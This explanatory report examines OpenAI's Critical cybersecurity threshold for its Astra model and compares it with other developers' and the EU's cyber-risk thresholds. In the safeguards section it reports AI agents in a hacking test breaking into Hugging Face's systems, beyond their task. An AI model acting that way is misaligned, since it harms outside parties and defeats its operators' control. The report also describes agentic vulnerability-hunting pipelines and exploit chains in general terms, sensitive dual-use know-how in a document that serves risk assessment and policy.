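# Critical cybersecurity ratings for frontier AI models and the risk to military, industrial and laboratory systems

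## Software flaws, exploits and why developers rate hacking ability

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, test how well those models can break into computer systems. OpenAI grades the result against two thresholds, High and Critical. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and develop ways to use them against many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the concern behind the threshold, which is that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

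### Flaws and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. Many vulnerabilities are mistakes in how a program handles memory, such as writing a few bytes past the end of the space it has set aside. Others are errors of logic, such as a login page that, under unusual conditions, lets a visitor in without a password. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a guide from a centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, also lists causes other than faulty code, including bad configuration and unexpected interactions between systems. The possible effects it describes range from exposure of someone's private data to physical damage and bodily injury.

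An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorized access or powers. Turning a flaw into an exploit can be most of the work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an exploit from a proof-of-concept, which shows only that a bug is real and reachable, not that an attacker could do harm with it. For example, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model from the AI developer Anthropic found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that a great deal of video software relies on. The flaw can crash the program, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a functioning exploit. A crash can still be harmful in itself. The same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls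 and other critical infrastructure, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it remotely.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. Some researchers count only flaws that attackers used before a patch was public. By that definition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, found 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks. The two reports count different things, but the gap between their figures suggests that common software contains far more undiscovered flaws than attackers have ever been caught using.

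Security researchers call a flaw an N-day once it is public and has a patch. It stays dangerous on every unpatched machine. Carlini and colleagues consider N-days in some ways the worse problem, because the patch shows an attacker where to look. The only protection for an unpatched machine is then the time an attacker needs to build the exploit, and a model that writes exploits in hours shortens that time.

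### From a web page to the whole machine

Browsers constantly run code from strangers, and their makers know they cannot remove every flaw from such large programs, so they plan for a malicious page taking over the part of the browser that displays it. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) describes the sandbox that Google Chrome adopted for this purpose at its launch. Chrome handles the contents of web pages in a separate process, whose permissions it removes beforehand. On Windows, each process has an access token, which identifies it and which the operating system checks whenever the process tries to open a file. Chrome gives the page-handling process a token that grants access to almost nothing.

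An attacker therefore needs a sequence of exploits, called an exploit chain, in which each exploit gets past one layer of defence. The attacker first uses a flaw in the page-handling code to run their own instructions. Cheng and colleagues compare complete success at this stage to taking control of one browser tab. Those instructions are still inside the sandbox, so the attacker needs another flaw to get out and act with an ordinary user's permissions. Those permissions don't allow the attacker to alter the core of the operating system or read other users' files. Gaining an administrator's powers from there is called privilege escalation, and it usually takes further flaws.

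The security company Kaspersky (2025) detected a chain of this sort in use in March 2025. The attackers sent personalised emails to media outlets, educational institutions and government organisations in Russia, and victims only had to click the link. The chain had at least two exploits, one to run code and one to escape Chrome's sandbox. Kaspersky recovered only the sandbox escape. Google patched the flaw behind it on 25 March, which Kaspersky reported was enough to block the entire attack, even though nobody had identified the flaw at the start of the chain. Defenders benefit from having to block only one exploit in a chain. The benefit shrinks if the attacker has spare exploits, which is one reason why it matters how easily flaws can be found.

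Attackers need to chain flaws together because one flaw seldom lets them do much. Carlini and colleagues explain that a single vulnerability often permits only one forbidden action, such as reading from protected memory or writing to it. Modern operating systems also randomize the layout of that memory, so an attacker who can write to it does not know what the write will hit and needs a separate flaw that reveals the layout.

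A system with up-to-date patches and several such layers is a hardened target, and there is evidence that hardening works. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022. They read this as a sign that the defences are working, but caution that attackers have also become better at hiding. All the sandbox escapes they examined from 2025 exploited the underlying operating system or the hardware. The Chrome team had acknowledged at the outset that the sandbox depends on the operating system for its security and cannot make up for flaws there.

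Some layers of defence may hold up better than others against AI models. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that impose a hard barrier from those that only make an attack tedious, and they expect the second kind to weaken because tedium doesn't slow a model down. In their tests on Linux, whose core runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview found a number of flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them after several thousand scans. When it started from an ordinary account on the machine, it chained two to four flaws into full control in nearly a dozen cases.

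### AI agents as bug hunters

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent combines a model with software that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results, so the agent can read files, run programs and try again after a failure. The operator gives the agent a goal and a budget, which may limit the number of steps, the time or the money. Cheng and colleagues report tests in which models had 300 turns per attempt on one set of exploit-writing tasks and two hours on another.

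Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and give an agent a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check, repeating this as often as needed. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem. For a large program, the researchers first have the model score each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. They then run many copies of the agent in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-scoring files. A final agent reads the reports and discards bugs that are real but trivial.

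Much of the agent's success comes from checking its own guesses. A standard diagnostic tool detects memory errors as the program runs, and it separates real flaws from false ones almost perfectly. When Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, all of them proved genuine. The tool does not detect logic errors. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview finds those too, but say they cannot confirm them with the same certainty.

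The cost is modest. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but that figure means little because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The user doesn't need much skill either. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

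In December 2025, Fouad Matin of OpenAI attributed the risk to a change in the models' ability to work for extended periods. He said in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* that defenders would easily catch the brute-force attacks this makes possible. That reassurance covers attacks on a live network that someone is monitoring, but not the search for flaws, which an attacker can run on a private copy of the software without touching the target.

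### Rating ability apart from safeguards

The same search procedure can help a maintainer find flaws to repair or a criminal find ways in. Specialists call such abilities dual-use, and OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) states that defensive and offensive work often draw on the same knowledge and techniques. Even writing exploits has a defensive purpose. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that, from the source code, appeared to be made harmless by a standard protection. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the protection did not apply.

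However, models do not improve at fixing flaws and exploiting them at the same rate. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Working from flaws it had found in Firefox, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained it for this, and Carlini and colleagues attributed the increase to general improvement in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer therefore has to measure a new model's ability to attack, and cannot assume it is poor because the model was not trained for it or because the previous model did badly.

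The rating measures a model's ability apart from the refusals, monitoring, access limits and security controls that restrain it. A separate assessment covers those safeguards. To approximate what a determined adversary could get out of the model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and gives it the best tools available. A Critical rating therefore describes what a model can do with few restrictions, and a member of the public using the released product should meet much more resistance. A rating of only the restricted product would be little guide to the danger once someone found a way past the restrictions.

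Safeguards have to cover two pathways to harm: misuse, in which a person uses the model to attack, and misalignment, in which the model does harm by acting outside its instructions, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a misalignment incident in 2026 in which agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of those agents. Vetting customers and refusing dangerous requests can stop misuse, but they do little about a model that oversteps while doing legitimate work. For that, OpenAI relies on training the model to stay within its authorised scope and on monitors that can halt it. Misalignment can also cause harm earlier than misuse, because a model can overstep inside the company during training or testing, before it has any customers.

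### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer defines levels of dangerous ability and commits itself to particular duties when a model reaches them. OpenAI credits METR, a non-profit evaluator of AI models, with first proposing such policies. OpenAI published its own in December 2023 and set the present thresholds in April 2025. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level. The policy covers only severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides.

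Such policies are voluntary, but California and the European Union now place legal duties on frontier developers. OpenAI addresses these duties in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. That framework's top tier for hacking ability repeats the wording of the Critical threshold almost exactly, but its definition of serious harm starts far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy, which can go beyond the law and which the company can revise.

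Earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The case for rating Astra higher rested partly on an exploit chain like the one in the browser example. In an expert-led test, opening a single file in a hardened browser let the model's code escape the sandbox and run commands on the machine.

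## What the Critical threshold says

A browser attack of that kind counts towards a Critical rating only if it fits the threshold's wording. OpenAI set out the current wording in April 2025. It has two conditions, and meeting either is enough.

A model with access to tools meets the exploit condition if it can, "without human intervention", find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". A model meets the attack condition if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a general goal.

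The exploit condition concerns breaking products, such as a browser or an operating system, which a tester can try on a private machine. The attack condition requires the model to run an operation, which means choosing a way into the target's network, moving through it, responding to the defenders and achieving what the person asked for. It might do this without a zero-day, for example by tricking an employee and then using ordinary administrative tools, as long as the overall strategy is new.

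### How Critical differs from High

A model reaches High when it removes bottlenecks that limit how far attackers can scale their operations. OpenAI's two examples are automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI introduces these with "including", so a model could presumably reach High in other ways.

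In general, High capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, whereas Critical ones create a meaningful risk of a new route "with no ready precedent". Suppose a criminal group breaks into ten companies a month by hand. If a model lets the group break into a thousand a month by the same methods, the existing risk grows, but defenders already know how to detect and recover from this kind of attack. If a model instead lets one member break into systems that had resisted every criminal group before, defenders may have no plan. OpenAI regards novel operations as generally the most serious threat because they are scarce and hard to predict.

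The distinction between High and Critical is harder to apply to hacking than it looks. Attackers already break in through unknown flaws, known as zero-days, and Google counted 90 of them used in 2025. There is no precedent for one person doing this across many hardened systems without a skilled team. The change is therefore in who can attack and how widely, but High is also meant to capture changes in how widely people can attack.

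OpenAI's own summaries describe High and Critical in similar terms. In December 2025, OpenAI described High as the ability to develop working remote zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Its summary of Critical, given when it announced Astra's rating in September 2026, differed mainly in the number of systems and the model's independence.

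### Severe harm and the five criteria

Both levels refer to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and deals with lesser harms through other policies.

To give a model either rating, a tester has to show only that it can do what the rating's conditions describe, not that severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, would result. OpenAI infers the danger from the ability, and that inference needs its own argument.

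The definition does its work at an earlier stage, when OpenAI decides which abilities to track at all. It tracks an area of capability if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable chain of causes by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm in that area.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a believable scenario in which the harm reaches the severe level.
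- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible way to put it right.

The High threshold can cover existing risks and still meet the net-new criterion, because an old kind of attack qualifies if AI makes it much cheaper or puts it within reach of people who could not manage it before. The criterion compares each model with the tools available at a fixed date. If OpenAI used current tools instead, every risk would gradually stop counting as net new as capable AI spread.

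Hacking fits the last criterion less clearly than releasing a pathogen does, since a software maker can patch a flaw and a company can restore its files from backups. But a patch can't reverse deaths during a blackout, and the criterion requires only that the harm be immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI used the same criteria to drop persuasion from the framework in April 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz took that to mean that OpenAI considers the harms of persuasion mundane and reversible, and he doubted that they would stay that way.

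### What the words leave open

OpenAI does not define "many" as either a number of systems or a share of those tested, and it does not explain what to count. For example, if a flaw in a shared component opens several products, it is unclear whether they count as one system or several.

"Hardened" is also undefined, although OpenAI distinguishes "reasonably hardened" targets at the High level from plain "hardened" ones at the Critical level. The closest thing to an example is in the first version of the policy, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which gives taking over an iPhone without any action by its owner as the kind of attack needed against hardened platforms. Testers have used the word for different levels of protection. In Astra's system card, the report on testing and safeguards released with the model, OpenAI says its own experts watched Astra break a hardened browser and operating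 system. OpenAI also reports there that Irregular, an outside tester, saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. These findings can both be correct if the two groups meant different levels of protection.

"Critical systems" could mean infrastructure such as power and water, or software that many people depend on. OpenAI's stated reason for the threshold mentions military and industrial systems, which suggests infrastructure, but the two targets its experts used in tests were a browser and an operating system, which suggests software. "Critical" is also the name of the threshold itself and, in the usual industry scoring of software flaws, the highest severity rating for a single flaw.

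"All severity levels" presumably refers to that scoring, though OpenAI names no scale. The sensible reading is that the model's exploits must extend up to the most severe. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude a model that produced only the most damaging exploits, which OpenAI cannot have intended. Scoring each flaw separately can also understate the severity of an exploit chain built from several medium-severity flaws.

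"Without human intervention" could rule out any human action at all, or only expert help. In its tests of Astra, OpenAI took it to rule out only expert help. Its staff could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they could not offer knowledge or ideas or steer its research. OpenAI's announcement summarizes the condition as "without a person guiding each step", which is looser still because, read strictly, it would allow a person to guide some of the steps.

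The OpenAI framework gives two examples of what counts as "novel": new zero-days and new methods of command and control, which is how an attacker sends instructions to machines already taken over. If one new zero-day is enough to make a strategy novel, a model could meet the attack condition with an otherwise routine plan. If it is not enough, OpenAI doesn't indicate how different from past attacks a plan has to be. Novelty is also not limited to the top level, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists technical novelty in finding and exploiting flaws among the signs of Tier 2, the equivalent of High.

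The definition requires that a model "can" do something but sets no success rate, so it does not distinguish a model that succeeds every time from one that succeeds once in five hundred attempts. It also sets no budget. An exploit that costs $50 in computing time and one that costs $5 million would count equally, although the lone attacker OpenAI is worried about could afford only the first.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group fills these gaps by making what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", based on test scores and all other available evidence. Automated tests have preset pass marks that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but the framework does not list the tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, notes the lack of detail about them.

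Because the Critical definition is loosely worded, an outsider who has all of OpenAI's test results still cannot work out whether the rating is right. This seems to me a bigger problem than those a precise rule would create, since OpenAI both applies the definition and bears the expense of a Critical rating. A rule such as "twenty products" would go out of date as software changed, and a developer could work to stay just under it. Mowshowitz raised the second problem in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, warning that a company can optimise for ticking boxes, and he concluded that the policy depends on people honouring its spirit.

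### Four constructed cases

A model that can break out of a browser only when the tester has switched off one of the browser's protections fails the exploit condition, because the browser is not hardened in that state and one browser is not many systems. The model also fails the attack condition, because an exploit in a laboratory is not yet an operation against anyone. It is uncertain which settings count. If many organisations run the browser with that protection off, perhaps because it interferes with older software, the weakened browser is the real-world system. OpenAI's testers faced a similar situation when Astra's first successful browser attack was on a build that, as the experts later found, lacked some of the released product's protections. OpenAI then had the model adapt the attack to the official release, which suggests that the testers did not consider the weaker build sufficient.

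A model that succeeds on only two hardened products is harder to rate. Two is not "many" in ordinary speech, but the exploit condition concerns what the model can do, and it may be able to break more than those two. If the testers tried only two products, the model could probably break others, but if they tried twenty and it failed on eighteen, its ability is narrow. The definition does not distinguish these situations. The attack condition uses the plural "hardened targets" without "many", so two complete and novel operations could satisfy it. The same narrow model might therefore miss Critical under the exploit condition but reach it under the attack condition.

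Suppose a model does all the work but stops every few hours, and a person has to restart it. The model fails the exploit condition under the strictest reading of "without human intervention", which would be an odd result because the person contributes no skill and a short script could do the same job. It passes under the rule OpenAI used for its own experts. The attack condition limits only what the person tells the model, so a restart is allowed there too. The case is less clear if the person looks at ten stalled attempts and restarts only the most promising, because choosing among them takes expertise and the definition doesn't specify how much a person may supply.

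A model that takes over poorly defended networks unaided meets neither condition, however many it takes over, because none of the targets is hardened. It may well reach High, since it removes a bottleneck to attacking at scale. The definition is clear here, but the result is questionable, because the harm from an attack depends on what the network controls as well as on how hard it was to enter, and a badly protected network could belong to a water company or a hospital. A model could in principle cause severe harm by attacking only weak targets and still not meet the definition of Critical.

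### "Cannot rule out" and "meets"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. This statement described the limits of OpenAI's evidence and was not yet a finding about the model. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the threshold.

Some tests can provide evidence that a model is below the threshold but can't show that it is above. For example, a test might give the model a description of a known flaw and require it to write an exploit. A model that fails is unlikely to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. A model that passes might still be unable to find them, so a pass removes a reason to think the model is below the threshold but doesn't show that it is above. OpenAI makes this point about some of its evaluations in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It also says that it has treated models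 as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

A model's failure in a test is not conclusive either. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because someone may later find a better way to elicit it. A developer with poor tests might be unable to rule out Critical even for a fairly weak model. Being unable to rule it out is therefore a reason for precaution, and OpenAI did tighten its security controls at that stage, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. To say that Astra met the threshold, OpenAI needed examples of the ability itself, and it cited the working exploit chains against the browser and the operating system.

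OpenAI says extreme caution is needed with models it expects to reach Critical, as well as those that already have. The 2023 version of its framework gave a hypothetical example in which staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will become Critical for hacking within six months.

### From four levels to two

OpenAI's December 2023 framework had four levels for hacking. The company said its estimates of where the upper three began were speculative and that it would refine them.

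| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with work other than programming, such as translation | Removed |
| Medium | Makes skilled operators much faster at key tasks, for example twice as fast | Removed |
| High | Develops proofs-of-concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out a detailed attack plan unaided | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
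| Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits across all software projects unaided, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Develops them in many hardened real-world critical systems unaided; the alternative about novel attacks is unchanged |

OpenAI removed Low and Medium because they had played no practical part in its decisions. More importantly, it changed "all software projects" to "many" systems. Read literally, the old condition was almost impossible to meet, since failing against a single program would have kept a model below Critical. Mowshowitz had objected to this in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and proposed "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage of" software projects instead. He also wanted "many" added before "hardened targets" in the attack condition, which he read as requiring success against all of them. OpenAI did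 not make that second change, so it remains unclear how many targets a model must attack.

He also complained that High and Critical were very close together. In 2023 both levels involved unaided work against hardened targets. They differed mainly in whether the model produced a proof-of-concept or a working exploit, and whether it followed a detailed plan or devised one. The April 2025 version lowered High to "reasonably hardened" targets, which widened the gap between the levels.

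OpenAI did not fully revise its reasoning to match the new threshold. In 2023 it wrote that exploits for "all software" would lead to catastrophe. In the April 2025 version it wrote that they could, but it kept the words "all software". A model that can break many systems is now rated Critical, but the reasoning still describes the danger of a model that can break everything. A model that can break many systems might be unable to break the particular ones on which a catastrophe depends.

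OpenAI also changed what its ratings measure. In 2023 it scored each model twice, before and after safeguards, so the same model could be Critical on the first score and Medium on the second. Since April 2025 it has rated capability alone. It also made the definition of harm more exact at that time, replacing "many individuals" with "thousands of people".

Press reports still reflect the older scheme. In December 2025 Axios called High the "second-highest level", which is accurate but suggests more levels than the current two. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists harmful persuasion among the areas the framework covers, more than a year after OpenAI removed it. The article also lists AI self-improvement, which became its own category only in the version that removed persuasion.

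### The unfinished rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of being Critical, OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and called for an approach that goes beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. Two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the April 2025 definition, and it appears not to have published a new definition by early December 2026.

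OpenAI has published only restatements of the Critical threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 adds examples to the wording, including campaigns that the model directs itself and the ability to adapt to hardened defences. These examples clarify what the attack condition involves, but do not specify how many systems count as "many". When OpenAI announced that document, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The September 2026 announcement of Astra's rating omits "tool-augmented" from its list of conditions, but its summary of the threshold assumes "the right tools and access", so the omission probably changes nothing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is organised around the safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from research to public release.

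Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises an essay OpenAI published on 30 November, which proposes that AI developers share a set of capability thresholds. The essay favours basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Unlike the Critical threshold, these thresholds would track general ability, with no direct reference to hacking. OpenAI suggests that the criteria for passing the first one should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

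## How other developers and public bodies set cyber thresholds

Developers have no shared threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The closest thing to a common view appears in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The Forum reports a consensus around two dangers: a model that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out a whole attack by itself. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a model that works by itself. Most of the other companies' thresholds describe the help a model gives an attacker or the harm that could follow.

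Each way of setting a threshold has a drawback. A company could base it on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It could instead use the level of risk, which is what ultimately matters, but nobody can estimate that reliably. According to the Forum, most developers use a model's abilities because they can test them, and because abilities track risk better than computing power does.

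### Google, Amazon and Microsoft: help to an attacker

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one level for hacking, "Cyber uplift level 1", where "uplift" means the help a model gives. A model reaches this level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. A model that raises the yearly chance of a $200 billion attack from 1% to 2% adds $2 billion a year in expected harm, even if it can't break into a hardened system without a person's help. A model that is very good at finding flaws might add less if defenders patch the flaws before attackers can use them. Google's definition gives no figure for how much help is "sufficient". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the company looks at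 how far a model, built into a larger system, could cut the cost of a high-impact attack.

Google tests for the critical level before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It bases its "early warning evaluations" on specific attack scenarios and gives the model extra tools and computing power, to approximate the systems that other people will build with it. It also sets an alert threshold, meant to catch a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response, which usually means more safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the tests turned out to be too easy, but an outsider would have trouble telling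 whether Google changed the threshold for that reason or for convenience.

Once a model reaches the critical level, Google can release it only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. The body considers a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. It may also consider whether other companies have already released equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since releasing Google's model would then add little risk. Google does not require these safeguards for internal use or further development of a model at the critical cyber level, whereas OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical.

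Google has revised the framework three times since May 2024, according to Google DeepMind's list of versions. In 2025 it still tested for Cyber Autonomy as a level separate from cyber uplift. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that one model reached neither cyber level but crossed the alert threshold for uplift. The current version has only the uplift level, so a model's autonomy counts only as far as it adds to the expected harm. The April 2026 revision also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these for misalignment and for weapons such as biological ones, but not for hacking.

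Amazon and Microsoft specify what kind of attacker a model would have to help to reach their thresholds. In wording collected by the Frontier Model Forum in January 2026, Amazon describes a moderately skilled attacker with about an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it would let this attacker find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools already allow.

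Microsoft has four levels, from Low to Critical. A model can reach Critical by giving a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or by enabling a well-funded expert to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets. The Forum observes that companies, unlike Microsoft, generally leave highly skilled attackers out of their thresholds, even though these attackers may do the most harm. Novices gain more from a capable model, but an expert team starts much closer to a catastrophic attack and may need help with only one step.

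### Meta: scenarios and their outcomes

Meta starts from the disasters it wants to prevent. It announced its present policy in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), replacing an older one. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists three cyber outcomes, each with a scenario that could lead to it:

- An attacker compromises an organisation much more cheaply or quickly than was possible before, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
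- A model automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular software, with the same consequences.
- Criminals automate fraud, extortion and scams on a scale that causes such harm.

The target in Meta's compromise scenario is an organisation with security "typical for that class of environment". Meta's older wording, recorded by the Frontier Model Forum, required an environment protected to best-practice standards, such as a fully patched one. The new wording can cover a hospital or water company with ordinary, weak defences, but OpenAI's Critical definition excludes such targets. The fraud scenario is broader still, since a scammer may not need to break into any system.

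Meta specifies zero-days that a team of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find. OpenAI's wording has no such time requirement. Meta's requirement would be hard to apply, because if a model found a flaw in an hour, a tester would have to estimate how long people would have taken.

Meta rates a model High if releasing it could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios. It rates a model Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if releasing it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and no safeguard can contain the risk under the planned form of release. Meta assigns the rating before it applies safeguards, yet this last condition depends on whether safeguards would work. Meta could monitor a model on its own servers, but users could remove the protections from a model that anyone can download. Two equally capable models could therefore get different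 ratings depending on how Meta planned to release them.

In July 2026 Meta applied the policy to its model Muse Spark 1.1. Meta reports in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it could not rule out a High cyber rating for the model without safeguards. With safeguards, it put the remaining risk at "moderate or lower" and released the model. Meta uses "reaching" High to mean only that it could not rule that rating out. For Astra, OpenAI treated reaching a rating and being unable to rule it out as separate findings.

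### Anthropic: no cyber threshold in the main policy

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July has four capability thresholds, none for hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research. The misalignment threshold could still cover hacking, for example if a model broke into the systems that monitor it, but the policy has no corresponding threshold for a person who uses a model to attack a power company.

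One possible reason is that Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An attack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would be severe harm under OpenAI's framework but might not meet Anthropic's definition.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The reports must cover at least the dangers that the four thresholds cover. Anthropic can add hacking, but the policy doesn't require it to. Anthropic also promises to analyse the risks of any newly released model that is significantly more capable than all the models it has already assessed publicly for the dangers the thresholds cover.

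Anthropic's voluntary policy sets no threshold for cyber offence, but the company addresses the risk in other documents. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and Anthropic responded with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that sorts models into tiers for several risks, including cyber offence. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments from June, would require developers to test for four risks, including offensive cyber operations, and answer to a public agency for them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company cited the thousands of serious vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found as evidence that such risks are real.

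Anthropic grades user requests in its products. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the safeguards on Fable 5, a model Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, sort cyber activity into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. These categories determine how the safeguards respond to a user, regardless of any rating the model has.

### The European code and a measurable alternative

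The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. Providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the code is meeting the law, which gives signatories more certainty and less paperwork. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance in other ways.

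ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists cyber offence as one of four risks to which signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must pay particular attention. The code's definition, which the evaluator METR restates in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A model adds to the risk if it makes such attacks significantly easier to begin or significantly more damaging. The definition is broad enough to include both models that help novices carry out attacks and models that attack on their own.

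The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) leaves each company to define and justify its own risk tiers. Signatories recognise that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The code therefore governs how a company reaches its rating more than what the rating means, so two companies could both comply while setting quite different thresholds.

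METR's draft sketches a more exact threshold. A model would cross it by succeeding half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, at no more than the cost of hiring experts. METR offers this as an illustration and does not recommend it as a standard. The sketch includes a success rate and a cost limit, both of which OpenAI's definition lacks. However, a company can measure performance on set challenges and still learn little about attacks on real networks, where a solution may not exist.

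### The definitions side by side

The Microsoft and Amazon rows use the January 2026 wording.

| Developer or standard | What it measures | Target | Autonomy required | Ability alone, or after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Absolute ability | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Full for exploits; a general goal only for attacks | Ability alone |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold | None | None | Risk Reports assess what remains after safeguards |
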